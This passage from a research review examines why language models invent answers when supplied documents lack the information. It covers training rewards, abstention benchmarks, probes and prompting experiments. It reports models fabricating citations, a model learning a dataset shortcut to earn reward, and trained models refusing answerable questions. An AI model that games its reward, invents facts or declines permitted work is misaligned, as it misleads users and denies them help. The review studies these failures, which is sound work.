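Suppose the documents don't give the minimum average, but the admissions assistant is 90% sure from its own knowledge that it is 65%. With k = 3, its expected score for answering is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 points, so it should answer, and it gets full marks if it is right. Joren and colleagues accept correct answers from a model's own knowledge, so they would not object. Under the stricter standard of faithfulness, the assistant has over-answered.

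A higher penalty is a poor remedy. The penalty k would have to exceed 9 to make the assistant abstain here, and the assistant would then also abstain whenever it was less than 90% sure that it had read a sufficient context correctly. The check can also penalize a faithful answer. If the university's page gives an outdated test score of 6.0 and the reference answer is 6.5, the assistant gets a higher reward for ignoring the page.

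*I-CALM* (2026) deals with abstaining when confidence is low, which it distinguishes from withholding an answer because the question is unsupported or underspecified. In the latter case, withholding is itself the correct response, and a measure of low-confidence abstention can miss it. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Refusal Index", the rank correlation between a model's probability of refusing a question and its probability of getting it wrong. A model could score perfectly on this index while answering from memory whenever its memory was good, regardless of what the supplied documents contained.

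Models may also be less well calibrated when the context is insufficient. Pan and colleagues tested 16 models and found that refusals corresponded less closely to errors when the supplied context lacked the true answer. They suggest that models rely too much on whatever context they have.

To reward faithfulness, the check has to know whether the context is sufficient and give credit for abstaining when it isn't.

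### Training on problems that all have answers

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, compared training with and without that credit. They trained four small models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. Each prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer, but on these problems only a correct answer earned a point.

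They then tested the models on problems that were missing necessary information. In one, someone erases a number from a row of consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard, the rest average 35 7/17, and the model has to find the erased number. In the original problem, the row began with 1, and without that fact the problem has no unique solution. A model trained only on solvable problems assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

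Correctness rewards made all four models more likely to answer unanswerable questions, which they already tended to do. On UMWP, a set of unanswerable word problems written by people, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of the questions before this training and 8% afterwards. Abstention also fell in the other three models, none of which had abstained often to begin with.

In a second version of the training, Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of the problems with unanswerable ones, where only "I don't know" earned the point. The table compares the models after each version. SelfAware contains unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located, and GSM8K contains solvable school math problems.

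| Model | UMWP, abstained: standard → with 10% | SelfAware, abstained: standard → with 10% | GSM8K, correct: standard → with 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% |

This is good evidence that the reward caused the loss of abstention, because both versions used the same algorithm and starting models. Neither used raters or a reward model, so training to please users can't explain the difference.

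It is harder to judge the size of the repair, because all the SelfAware questions in this test were unanswerable and all the answerable questions were mathematical. A model that abstained on 99% of SelfAware might also decline factual questions it could answer. OpenAI's o3-mini made the unanswerable training problems by altering solvable ones, and only about 87% of its alterations were valid in a manual check. The scoring also counted only the exact phrase "I don't know" as an abstention, so a response that described the gap in other words counted as an answer.

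A mathematics problem with a missing condition resembles an insufficient context, except that a model can rarely answer it from memory. The experiment is therefore better evidence about invented answers, like the 75% minimum, than about remembered ones, like the true 65%.

### Twenty datasets on when to abstain

*AbstentionBench* covers more kinds of question and follows one model family through every stage of training. Its researchers, at Meta, assembled over 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets and sorted them into six scenarios:

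| Scenario | Why the model should abstain | Datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified context | The context lacks a key detail and would allow an answer if it had more information | ALCUNA, BBQ, BIG-Bench Disambiguate, GPQA-Abstain, GSM8K-Abstain, MediQ, MMLU-Math-Abstain, MuSiQue, QASPER, SQuAD 2.0, UMWP, WorldSense |
| Underspecified intent | The question itself is unclear | SituatedQA, parts of CoCoNot and Known Unknown Questions (KUQ) |
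| Answer unknown | Nobody has an agreed answer | BIG-Bench Known Unknowns, parts of CoCoNot and KUQ |
| False premise | The question assumes something untrue | FalseQA, (QA)², parts of CoCoNot and KUQ |
| Stale | The answer may have changed since training | FreshQA, part of CoCoNot |
| Subjective | The answer depends on personal views | MoralChoice, parts of CoCoNot and KUQ |

"Underspecified context", which is close to what Joren and colleagues call insufficient context, accounts for 12 of the 20 datasets. These 12 differ in how much they leave out. SQuAD 2.0, MuSiQue and QASPER supply relevant text that lacks the answer, much like the admissions assistant's documents. For GSM8K-Abstain, the researchers deleted everything before the final question, and for MediQ they removed all the information about the patient. An average over these datasets therefore combines results for incomplete documents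 with results for missing ones.

The main score is abstention recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains, so the over-answering rate is 100% minus recall. A small judge model, Llama 3.1 8B, labels the abstentions, and it agreed with human labels 88% of the time. Caveats and partial answers count as abstentions, as do plain refusals. PFaithBench is stricter and classifies a disclaimer followed by an answer as an answer.

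### Tülu 3, stage by stage

These are Tülu 3's averages over all the datasets after each stage of training, starting from a pretrained Llama 3.1 model:

| Stage | 8B: abstention recall | 8B: accuracy | 70B: abstention recall | 70B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 44% | 42% | 49% | 50% |
| Instruction tuning | 43% | 65% | 57% | 70% |
| DPO | 53% | 74% | 67% | 79% |
| Correctness rewards | 51% | 75% | 66% | 79% |

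DPO raised average abstention by 10 points at both model sizes. Correctness rewards then lowered it by 2 points in the smaller model and 1 in the larger. The scoring argument predicts a drop, but this one is much smaller than the one Shi and colleagues found, and so small a change is uncertain because the judge is imperfect. Tülu's final stage also rewarded the model for following instructions that a program can check, so it wasn't a pure test of rewards for correct answers.

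Abstention on underspecified contexts dropped sharply at instruction tuning and was below the pretrained model's level at the end of training, while most other scenarios improved through instruction tuning and DPO. The researchers suspect that the tuning data contained few examples of underspecified contexts.

The test may exaggerate the contrast. Tülu's training data includes the training portion of CoCoNot, so it contains questions similar to the CoCoNot test questions used in five of the six scenarios, all but underspecified context. The pretrained model is also hard to compare against, because it answered fewer than half of the answerable questions correctly and the judge may have misclassified some of its rambling as uncertainty.

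*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) reports similar timing for a different fault, fabricated citations. Naboulsi put 900 questions to the four checkpoints of Tülu 3 8B, Tülu 3 70B and OLMo 2 13B, and checked whether the works they cited existed and supported their claims. Fabrication rose steeply at instruction tuning and then levelled off. On questions about real but obscure works, the estimated rate rose from 4.8% for pretrained models to 56.7% at the end of training.

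Much of the rise reflects the models starting to include citations at all. The share of responses with a citation grew by 40 to 50 percentage points at instruction tuning, by 18 to 21 at DPO and by less than one in the last stage. The questions came without documents, so the models made up these citations from memory.

Naboulsi's study partly responds to Kalai and colleagues, who name a lack of knowledge and an incentive to guess as causes but do not separate them experimentally. Naboulsi tried to separate them by comparing obscure works with works that don't exist. A model can rarely cite either correctly, but the honest response to each is different because only the obscure work has a real citation. Naboulsi predicted that training would raise fabrication most for the obscure works, but the results did not show this. Naboulsi concludes that a rewarded habit of guessing is possible but unproven,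 and that proving it would require changing the reward during training. Shi and colleagues did something similar for mathematics, but they changed the problems along with the reward.

### Reasoning models that learned by imitation

The best-known result from *AbstentionBench* is that reasoning models abstained 24 percentage points less on average than their instruction-tuned counterparts. Abstention recall fell from 66% for Llama 3.3 70B to 46% for DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B, and from 71% for Qwen 2.5 32B to 43% for s1.1. These are relative drops of about 30% and 39%. Accuracy on answerable questions rose by 3 and 5 points, respectively.

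The decline appeared even on mathematics and science questions, the reasoning models' strongest subjects. When the researchers raised s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens, its accuracy improved, but its abstention stayed level or fell.

These pairs are weaker evidence about correctness rewards than they appear. The DeepSeek model in the test is a distillation, a Llama model trained to imitate reasoning written by the full DeepSeek R1. s1.1 also learned from written examples of reasoning. Correctness rewards shaped R1, but the two tested models may have come to abstain less simply because their examples nearly always ended in an answer. The drop in abstentions would then be partly an effect of instruction-tuning data.

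OpenAI's o1, which did learn to reason through reinforcement learning, had a recall of 66%, close to GPT-4o's 69%. The two models aren't a matched pair, and OpenAI may have used other training to teach o1 to abstain. Still, o1 shows that a model can learn to reason through rewards and keep most of its abstentions.

### Newer models and missing context

Tests on newer models have had mixed results. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) tested nine models with and without a search tool on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Their underspecified questions include ambiguous ones, such as what the capital of Georgia is, without saying whether Georgia is the country or the US state.

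On these questions, the models abstained only 27.7% of the time on average without search and 22.0% with it. Two comparisons bear on reasoning:

| Model | Abstained without search | Abstained with search |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B Instruct | 24.2% | 22.3% |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 31.9% | 23.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.2% | 19.5% |
| o4-mini | 26.6% | 23.3% |

The reasoning model abstained more than its counterpart in three of the four comparisons and was less than a point behind in the fourth. Raising o4-mini's reasoning effort from low to high reduced abstention across all the unanswerable questions only slightly, from 46.6% to 45.4%. In PFaithBench, by contrast, thinking mode increased over-answering in 10 of 12 models. Reasoning models seem to differ too much in their training for "reasoning" to be a proxy for correctness rewards.

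Search had a more consistent effect, lowering abstention on underspecified questions in seven of the nine models. Kalai and colleagues' argument about retrieval suggests that models will keep guessing when given documents, but not that documents will make them guess more. A more likely reason for the increase is that relevant-looking passages make an answer seem available.

### How much user satisfaction has to explain

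Tülu 3's abstention on underspecified contexts fell sharply before preference training began. If preference training were the main cause of over-answering, the fall should have come during DPO, but average abstention rose by 10 points at that stage. Preferences could still have entered indirectly through the instruction-tuning examples, as they may have through the ShareGPT examples.

The 10-point rise at DPO doesn't refute the user-satisfaction hypothesis, because Tülu's preference data evidently favoured abstaining at least sometimes, unlike the simulated customer in the Marketplace experiment. The rise is also an average over six scenarios, so it doesn't show how much DPO helped when the context was missing information.

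Zahraei and colleagues found that DPO also made the same Tülu models less faithful to reports the models disagreed with. Preference training can therefore make a model more likely to acknowledge missing information in general and less likely to repeat what a document says.

Shi and colleagues' results show that a model can become more prone to over-answer even when user satisfaction isn't part of the reward. An assistant could therefore invent the 75% minimum without having been trained on thumbs-up ratings, and removing those ratings from training might not stop it. Where developers mix the two rewards in a single stage, as DeepSeek did for R1, even a full set of checkpoints wouldn't separate their effects. To separate them, developers would have to run that stage twice from the same starting model, once with each reward, and test both copies on documents that lack the answer.

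## Whether models notice the gap, and what an explicit instruction changes

An assistant that invents a 75% minimum may have overlooked that the admissions pages give none. It may have noticed and answered anyway, or it may have filled the gap because nobody told it to stay within the pages. The student sees the same wrong answer in all three cases, but the remedies differ. If the model overlooks the gap, telling it to abstain when information is missing may change nothing. If it notices the gap and answers anyway, the remedy has to change how it responds to gaps it notices. If nobody told it to stay within the pages, adding that instruction should help.

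### Noticing without abstaining

Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, measured noticing and abstaining separately. They gave reasoning models problems that lacked necessary information. In one, Jenny gives a third of a pizza to Bill and a quarter to Mark, then eats two slices herself. The problem asks how many slices are left but never gives the total. A judge model read each response and recorded whether it pointed out the missing information and whether it abstained in the end. From these two rates, the researchers estimated how often a model acts on what it has noticed:

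abstention at detection = P(abstains, given that it mentions the gap) ≈ abstention rate / detection rate

The estimate assumes that every response that abstains also mentions the gap, which was true of all 200 abstentions that annotators checked.

Gu and colleagues report that frontier models did well on complete problems but abstained on only 18.6% to 41.4% of incomplete ones. They also report 18.6% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a small distilled model, so the range may not be limited to frontier models.

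They then studied that model and Qwen3-30B-Thinking in more detail, with a special prompt and with two kinds of training. Subtracting the abstention rate from the detection rate gives the share of problems on which a model mentioned the gap but answered anyway:

| Model | Abstained | Mentioned the gap, then answered | Did not mention the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, original | 18.6% | 26.7% | 54.7% |
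| DeepSeek, prompted to check first | 52.7% | 3.8% | 43.5% |
| DeepSeek, plain reinforcement learning | 52.7% | 12.0% | 35.3% |
| DeepSeek, Judge-Then-Solve | 88.5% | 0.2% | 11.3% |
| Qwen, original | 21.1% | 31.8% | 47.1% |
| Qwen, prompted to check first | 65.8% | 7.0% | 27.2% |
| Qwen, plain reinforcement learning | 63.6% | 5.8% | 30.6% |
| Qwen, Judge-Then-Solve | 72.4% | 0.5% | 27.1% |

The original models often noticed the gap and answered anyway, but this accounts for only a third of DeepSeek's failures and two-fifths of Qwen's. In the rest, the response showed no sign that the model had noticed.

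The prompt told the models to check whether they had all the necessary information and to say so if they didn't. It removed most of the cases in which a model mentioned the gap but answered anyway, which suggests that many of those failures came from a lack of instruction. It helped less when models overlooked the gap, and these cases made up 92% of DeepSeek's remaining failures and 80% of Qwen's.

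The split is approximate because it relies on what the models wrote. A model could notice a gap without mentioning it, and a prompt that asks for a check may only make it mention more of the gaps it notices. The judge agreed with human annotators on about 96% of 300 responses, but the annotators read the same text, so they also couldn't tell when a model had noticed a gap without mentioning it.

### Judging before solving

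Both kinds of training rewarded abstention, which ordinary correctness rewards never do. In plain reinforcement learning, a model earned 1 point for abstaining on an incomplete problem or solving a complete one, lost 1 for abstaining on a complete one, and got 0 for any other mistake.

Gu and colleagues' method, Judge-Then-Solve, makes the model judge whether a problem is answerable before solving it. The model lists what the problem provides, checks whether anything necessary is missing, and writes "ANSWERABLE" or "UNANSWERABLE". If the verdict is "UNANSWERABLE", it must stop reasoning and abstain. The researchers taught this format with 1,091 examples, then used reinforcement learning with extra reward for following the format and for a final reply that matched the verdict. A small length adjustment favoured shorter responses when the model had wrongly answered an incomplete problem.

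After this training, the models abstained on more than 99% of the problems where they mentioned a gap. Much of that figure comes from the format, which forbids the model to continue after an "UNANSWERABLE" verdict. The change in detection is more informative. DeepSeek's detection rate rose from 45.3% to 88.7%, compared with 56.5% with the prompt alone. Qwen's rose to 72.9%, almost the same as the 72.8% it reached with the prompt alone. Qwen still missed more than a quarter of the gaps, and the training only made it abstain more consistently when it noticed one.

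The training also made the models decline problems they could have solved. After training, DeepSeek answered 92.4% of the complete problems and Qwen 94.7%, compared with 100% for the original models and about 99% with the prompt. Gu and colleagues ran each training setup only once, so some differences between methods may be due to chance.

The tests used mathematics, history, science and medical questions with information removed, rather than questions about a set of documents. In the pizza problem, a model is likely to notice the missing number when it tries to do the sum. An admissions assistant has no calculation that would reveal the gap, and its pages may contain another figure that looks like the one it needs.

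### Interrupting a model as it reasons

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim, in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, that reasoning models recognise unanswerable problems but fail to act on it. A lack of instruction does not explain the failure, because they told five models to use only the information provided, make no further assumptions, and reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information. The models still abstained on only 17% to 54% of the unanswerable competition problems, which came from the dataset behind *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, and on 31% to 82% of the simpler word problems in UMWP.

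Some of the failures shouldn't count as over-answering, because the model never gave the user an answer. One problem used an operation, ⊗, without defining it, and a model kept returning to the same sentence about it until it reached the 10,000-token limit. Liu and colleagues call this "cognitive fixation". In other failures, the model made up the missing information, such as a handling charge for an appliance advertised on television.

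The researchers interrupted the reasoning in the failed responses at natural breaks and asked the model to answer immediately. It could then correctly reply "I don't know" in more than half of the fixated responses and in a notable share of those with made-up answers. When they asked it why the problem was unanswerable, it often gave the right reason.

Both tests may overstate how often models recognize that a problem is unanswerable. A long response has many breaks, and a model with a 5% chance of replying "I don't know" at each of 20 breaks would do so at least once in 64% of responses. The request for an explanation also reveals that the problem is unanswerable, so a correct reply shows that the model can find the flaw once told there is one, but not that it had already found it.

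Liu and colleagues also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell answerable from unanswerable problems using the model's internal activations. Accuracy rose as the reasoning went on and exceeded 80% for most models by the end, compared with 50% for guessing. By then the model may have written several remarks about missing information, and the probe could be detecting traces of those remarks rather than an unstated judgement.

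The models were also less confident in "I don't know" during failed responses than during successful abstentions. Partial recognition too weak to stop the reasoning would explain this at least as well as full recognition, so "err knowingly" seems too strong.

The researchers could still use the signal by monitoring it during reasoning and steering the model towards abstaining when it appeared. Abstention on the competition problems rose from 17% to 61% for R1-Distill-Llama-8B and from 54% to 78% for Qwen3-14B, while accuracy on the answerable problems changed by less than three percentage points in every model. The models gave a correct reason for most of the additional abstentions.

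### Hidden states on document questions

In an earlier study, *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023) gave three instruction-tuned models questions about passages that did or did not contain the answer. They used one prompt that only asked for an answer and another that also explained what to do if the question was unanswerable. They then trained a probe on the model's activations for the first token of its response, using 800 examples.

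They scored both the responses and the probe by F1, which treats "unanswerable" as the label to find:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of "unanswerable" labels that were right, and recall is the share of unanswerable questions that got the label. The scores are for Flan-T5-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter model. The last column, calculated from the mix of questions in each test, shows what a system would score by labelling every question unanswerable.

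| Dataset | Responses, ordinary prompt | Responses, prompt with hint | Probe, ordinary prompt | Always "unanswerable" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 37.3 | 91.5 | 89.9 | 66.7 |
| Natural Questions | 5.7 | 85.6 | 86.1 | 81.6 |
| MuSiQue | 8.2 | 74.7 | 77.5 | 57.4 |

With the ordinary prompt, the model answered most of the unanswerable questions, even though its activations distinguished them fairly well from the answerable ones. With the hint, its responses identified unanswerable questions about as well as the probe did, while the probe's own scores barely changed. The hint therefore seems to have changed how the model used information already in its activations. The evidence is good for SQuAD and MuSiQue but weak for Natural Questions, where the probe does barely better than labelling every question unanswerable.

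A probe can find information that the model never uses. To check for this, Slobodkin and colleagues removed the signal from the activations of a larger model, Flan-UL2, as it began to respond to SQuAD questions. Its F1 for recognising unanswerable questions fell from 50.1 to 31.2, so the signal had been affecting its responses. The removal also lowered exact-match accuracy on answerable questions from 87.1% to 82.0%.

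These models are much weaker than current ones, and the probe may partly detect how closely a passage matches the question. A probe trained on one dataset did worse on the others, but still better than a similar probe on the model's first layer, where the words have not yet been put in context. The hint also lowered scores on answerable questions by an average of about 8%.

### The effect of one added instruction

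In a pilot, Mohammadi tested whether a model stays within supplied documents, with and without an instruction to do so. Neither Gu and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues tested this. The pilot has five scenarios, including the admissions case, each with a three-part question. For each scenario, Mohammadi wrote six versions of the reference material, covering one, two or all three parts. The resulting 30 cases contain 50 covered parts and 40 uncovered ones.

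Some versions are misleading. In a scenario about the health surcharge that UK visa applicants pay, one version says that the charge applies and that family members have the same entitlement as the main visa holder. It never says what the entitlement is, but a reader could easily conclude that the whole family gets free healthcare.

The basic prompt told the model only that it was an advisory assistant and that the supplied text was its reference material. The other prompt added two sentences, which Mohammadi describes as one. The first was "Answer only from the reference material above", and the second told the model to say so if the material did not cover part of the question. The pilot doesn't show which sentence mattered more.

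Mohammadi ran each case five times per prompt on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, and on Llama 3.1 8B. Claude Haiku 4.5 also judged the responses:

| Measure | Haiku, basic | Haiku, instructed | Llama, basic | Llama, instructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncovered parts with an unsupported claim | 71% | 0% | 90% | 6% |
| Covered parts with an added claim | 25% | 2% | 26% | 8% |
| Covered parts left unanswered | 0% | 0% | 1% | 7% |
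| All parts handled correctly | 54% | 99% | 44% | 87% |

In the admissions scenario, Haiku had filled half of the gaps and Llama 85% of them. With the instruction, neither filled any.

Most of the unsupported claims under the basic prompt therefore came from models that nobody had told to stay within the material. Both models could hold back, but Llama did so less precisely and also began to withhold answers that the material contained.

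The pilot is too small to show that Haiku's rate is zero. The five runs of each case are not independent, and if the 40 uncovered parts are treated as the sample, zero failures is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%. The gaps were also fairly easy to spot, because each version of the material was short and left out everything about the uncovered part.

### Answers stronger than the source

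With the instruction in place, the remaining errors were mostly in the parts that the material covered. The models rarely added a new fact but sometimes overstated the material, often by reducing it to a yes or no. According to the material, many job sites prohibit bots, but a model asked whether bots were allowed answered "No". The material listed consent and a contract as examples of a lawful basis for using someone's data, but a model answered that explicit consent was necessary.

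An instruction to answer only from the material may not prevent this, because the model is using the material. The student who reads "the score needed is 6.5" gets a figure from the university's own page, but might rule out a programme that accepts 6.0.

The judge often missed such errors. When Mohammadi had the larger Claude Sonnet 5.5 score the same responses, the measured rate of added claims on covered parts rose from 2% to 17% for the instructed Haiku and from 8% to 19% for the instructed Llama. Unsupported claims on uncovered parts hardly changed, at 2% and 9%, so the main effect of the instruction holds under both judges. But the first judge made the instructed models look more faithful than they were.

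Changing the judge also removed the difference between the models under the basic prompt. With Haiku as judge, Haiku handled 10 percentage points more of the parts correctly than Llama. With Sonnet as judge, Haiku was 2 points behind, well within the margin of error. Haiku may have favoured its own responses, or it may have been lenient with both models. Mohammadi's data can't distinguish between these explanations, and Mohammadi used no judge from outside the Claude family.

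Mohammadi also labelled some responses by hand without seeing the judge's verdicts. In the sample from the instructed runs, the labels matched Haiku's on 20 of 30 parts and Sonnet's on 22. Re-reading showed that some of the disagreements were Mohammadi's own mistakes, such as treating a close paraphrase as an added claim. People and judge models could easily determine whether a response answered a part, but had trouble determining whether it had slightly overstated the source.

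RAGAS, a widely used automatic measure of faithfulness, was less suitable. It marked down all 20 responses in an earlier sample, including five that Mohammadi considered clean. It counts "I don't have that information" as a statement the context doesn't support, so a developer who used it to train or select models would penalise honest abstentions.

### When a passage supplies the wrong answer

An instruction to use only the documents gives no protection if the documents are wrong. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) tested three small models on questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA. In the missing-evidence condition, Setiawan replaced the supporting passages with five highly ranked search results that lacked the answer. In the misleading condition, Setiawan kept one supporting passage but replaced its answer with a false one. For example, "Anne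 Archer" replaced "Tami Lynn" in a passage about who sang a particular song.

When the prompt told the models to abstain if the context lacked enough information, they answered at most 1% of the questions with missing evidence but an average of 41.6% of those with a misleading passage. Rates for questions with a misleading passage ranged from 13.6% for Phi-4-mini on HotpotQA to 74.3% for Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions. Asking the models to first reason about whether the context was sufficient lowered the average only to 37.8%.

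Setiawan counts all of these answers as failures, but about 63% were faithful because they repeated the planted answer, which the passage supported. Joren and colleagues would call the context sufficient, and the correct answer in PFaithBench is the one the passage gives, even when it is fictional. If someone changed the university's page to say 75%, an assistant that repeated the figure would pass PFaithBench's test and fail Setiawan's.

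The other answers are harder to justify. About 3% gave the true answer despite the passage, and roughly a third gave something else. Some of these may be variants of the planted answer that the automatic matching missed, but the rest were unfaithful by any definition. A passage that seems to answer the question may encourage a model to answer even when it doesn't use what the passage says.

To catch false passages, Setiawan had each model answer again without the documents and abstain if its two answers conflicted. The answer rate on misleading questions fell to 13.3%, but on questions with good evidence it also fell, from 79.3% to 33.4%. An admissions assistant using this check would abstain when a rule had changed after its training, because its outdated memory would conflict with the correct documents.

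### Why PFaithBench still finds over-answering

Zhang and colleagues also told models to abstain when the context was insufficient, yet over-answering averaged about 39%. The models' lack of ability can't fully explain the contrast with the other tests, because some of the same models took part in them. These rates are all from prompts that told the model to abstain or point out the gap:

| Test | What the context lacked | Llama 3.1 8B answered anyway | Phi-4-mini answered anyway |
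|---|---|---|---|
| Mohammadi's pilot | Everything on one part of the question | 6% | Not tested |
| Setiawan, Natural Questions | Every supporting passage | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Setiawan, HotpotQA | Every supporting passage | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| PFaithBench, single passage | The words that gave the answer | 45.4% | 22.6% |
| PFaithBench, several passages | One of the necessary passages | 56.6% | 38.7% |

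The most likely reason for the difference is how each study removed the evidence. Setiawan used questions from HotpotQA and took out all of the supporting passages. Zhang and colleagues also used HotpotQA questions, but they replaced one supporting passage and left the others, which still discuss the right people and places.

Question difficulty seems to matter less, at least for Llama 3.1 8B. With sufficient context, it answered single-passage and multi-passage questions about equally well (73.4% and 73.8%). With insufficient context, it over-answered multi-passage questions 11 percentage points more often. Other models did find the multi-passage questions harder, so difficulty may explain part of their increase in over-answering.

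Some of the multi-passage rate may come from flawed test items. Human checkers rejected nearly a quarter of the rewritten single passages, but all 1,000 multi-passage items stayed in the benchmark, and in some of those the remaining passages may still answer the question. However, Llama also over-answered on 45% of the single-passage items, which went through the stricter check.

The response format could also have made abstaining easier in Setiawan's test. The models had to fill in a field with "answer" or "abstain", so every response included an explicit choice. Even without an instruction to abstain, Llama answered fewer than 4% of the questions with missing evidence. PFaithBench offers "I don't know" in the prompt but doesn't require a separate decision. An experiment that used one format and varied only the removal method would show how much of the difference comes from the format and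 how much from the method.

Larger models may over-answer less, but not reliably. On the single-passage items, Llama-3.1-70B over-answered 21.0% of the time, less than half as often as the 8B version, but the much newer Qwen3.6-27B did so 54.5% of the time with thinking on. *AbstentionBench* also found that a carefully written system prompt increased abstention without solving the problem.

PFaithBench doesn't record whether a model noticed the gap before answering. Its prompt already contains the instruction, so a missing instruction can't be the cause of its failures. The pattern in the table suggests that models often overlook small gaps, as they did in most of the failures that remained after Gu and colleagues' prompt. But that prompt applied to a different kind of problem, and some of the PFaithBench models may have noticed the gap and answered anyway.

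### What developers advise

Anthropic's *Reduce hallucinations*, a guide to prompting its Claude models, recommends telling the model it may admit uncertainty and says this can "drastically reduce false information". One of its sample prompts asks for an analysis of a company report and gives the model a sentence to use if the report lacks the information it needs. Mohammadi's result for Claude Haiku 4.5 supports this advice, at least for obvious gaps. OpenAI's guide for GPT-5.2 similarly tells developers to forbid the model from inventing figures.

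For documents longer than about 20,000 tokens, the guide suggests having the model first copy out the relevant passages word for word. In an example about privacy law, Anthropic tells the model to write "No relevant quotes found" if there are none, and otherwise to base its analysis only on the quotes. This could help a model notice a gap as well as act on it. An admissions assistant that had to quote the rule on minimum averages would find nothing to quote. It would also have copied out the word "most" before reporting the English test score. But if its search had returned another department's minimum, the assistant could quote it accurately and still give the student the wrong answer.

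## Training models both to answer and to abstain

Instructing models to stay within the supplied documents prevents many unsupported answers, but models still miss smaller gaps in what the documents cover. Researchers have tried to fix this in training by changing the data or the reward. Each fix also tests a suspected cause. For example, if models give fewer unsupported answers when only the training data change, the old data were probably part of the problem.

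### Keeping the most faithful responses

Wu and colleagues, whose two-stage experiment showed that chat data can make a model less faithful, got better results by mixing chat and document tasks in one stage. Their method RESET improves on the mixture in four steps:

1. Train the model on the mixture.
2. Have it write seven responses to each of a sample of training prompts, under settings that make its choice of words more or less random.
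3. Score the responses and keep the best one for each prompt.
4. Train the model for one more pass over the kept responses, 8,000 in total.

The score is

score = match with the reference answer + 2 × (faithfulness or response quality)

where faithfulness counts for prompts with a document and quality counts for open-ended requests. In a second version, the researchers sampled twice as many responses but kept only 2,000.

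| Training of Vicuna-7B | Faithfulness, abstractive tasks | Faithfulness, extractive tasks | Response quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture only | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Mixture, then RESET with 8,000 responses | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.76 |
| Mixture, then RESET with 2,000 responses | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.77 |

The 0.85 may be an error, since the three dataset scores it should summarise average 0.88. Either way, faithfulness improved without loss of quality. Both versions of RESET also raised faithfulness from 0.80 to 0.95 on WikiSum, a summarisation dataset that the researchers kept out of training.

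RESET trains a model towards its highest-scoring responses, much as preference training does. Its success suggests that this kind of optimisation need not harm faithfulness if the score includes faithfulness. However, RESET used the same automatic measures to select the training responses and to evaluate the final model, so the model may partly have learned habits that raise those scores, such as copying phrases from the passage. RESET also never rewarded the model for honestly abstaining on a document question, because every such question came with a passage that contained the answer.

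### Pairing each question with a gap

Zhang and colleagues did reward abstaining. They built about 4,000 training examples in the same way as PFaithBench, though without the human checks, and trained small models with GRPO using these rewards:

| Response | Sufficient context | Insufficient context |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | +1 | −1 |
| Wrong answer | 0 | −1 |
| Abstention | −1 | +1 |

When the context is insufficient, even a correct answer loses a point. The reward therefore discourages the admissions assistant from giving the true 65% minimum from memory, which a penalty for wrong answers alone would not do.

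Suppose a model thinks the context is sufficient with probability s, and that its answer would then be correct with probability q. Its expected scores are

answering: sq − (1 − s)

abstaining: (1 − s) − s

Answering is better than abstaining when s, the probability that the context is sufficient, is greater than 2 / (3 + q), regardless of how well the model remembers the fact. For a model that reads reliably (q close to 1), this threshold is about one half, so the model should answer whenever the context is more likely than not to be sufficient.

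The researchers then varied where the examples came from. In one version, each question appeared with both its sufficient and its insufficient context. In the other two, the answerable and unanswerable examples came from different datasets, one with questions that need several passages and the other with questions that need only one. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Training | Several passages: over-answering | Several passages: over-abstaining | Single passage: over-answering | Single passage: over-abstaining |
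|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of this training | 56.6% | 6.5% | 45.4% | 6.0% |
| Paired contexts | 18.1% | 10.6% | 13.6% | 7.7% |
| Answer with several passages, abstain with one | 63.4% | 2.6% | 1.4% | 61.7% |
| Abstain with several passages, answer with one | 3.3% | 95.6% | 83.2% | 1.0% |

The mismatched training taught Llama to earn the reward by recognising which dataset a question came from, without checking whether the passages contained the answer. An admissions assistant could learn a similar shortcut if all its answerable examples concerned entry requirements and all its unanswerable ones concerned visas. It might then invent a grade requirement missing from its documents and decline visa questions that the documents answer.

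The shortcut was much weaker in Qwen3-4B, which over-answered at most 36% of the time after either kind of mismatched training. But paired contexts still produced the highest joint score for all four models on all four parts of PFaithBench. Two of those parts came from a dataset not used in training, so the models had learned more than patterns specific to their training sets.

Pairing also gives a model practice with hard cases, because the insufficient context stays on topic. In Franzone and colleagues' legal benchmark, the four models that wrote responses abstained correctly 95% of the time when given random passages, and 74% of the time when a keyword search had chosen passages that seemed relevant but lacked the answer. Abstention examples built from random passages would mostly teach models to handle the easy cases.

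### How many questions should have answers

In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues varied the share of training examples with sufficient context. These are Llama-3.1-8B's averages over the four parts of PFaithBench:

| Examples with sufficient context | Over-answering | Over-abstaining | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.1% | 74.4% | 0.0% |
| 25% | 16.3% | 15.7% | 52.8% |
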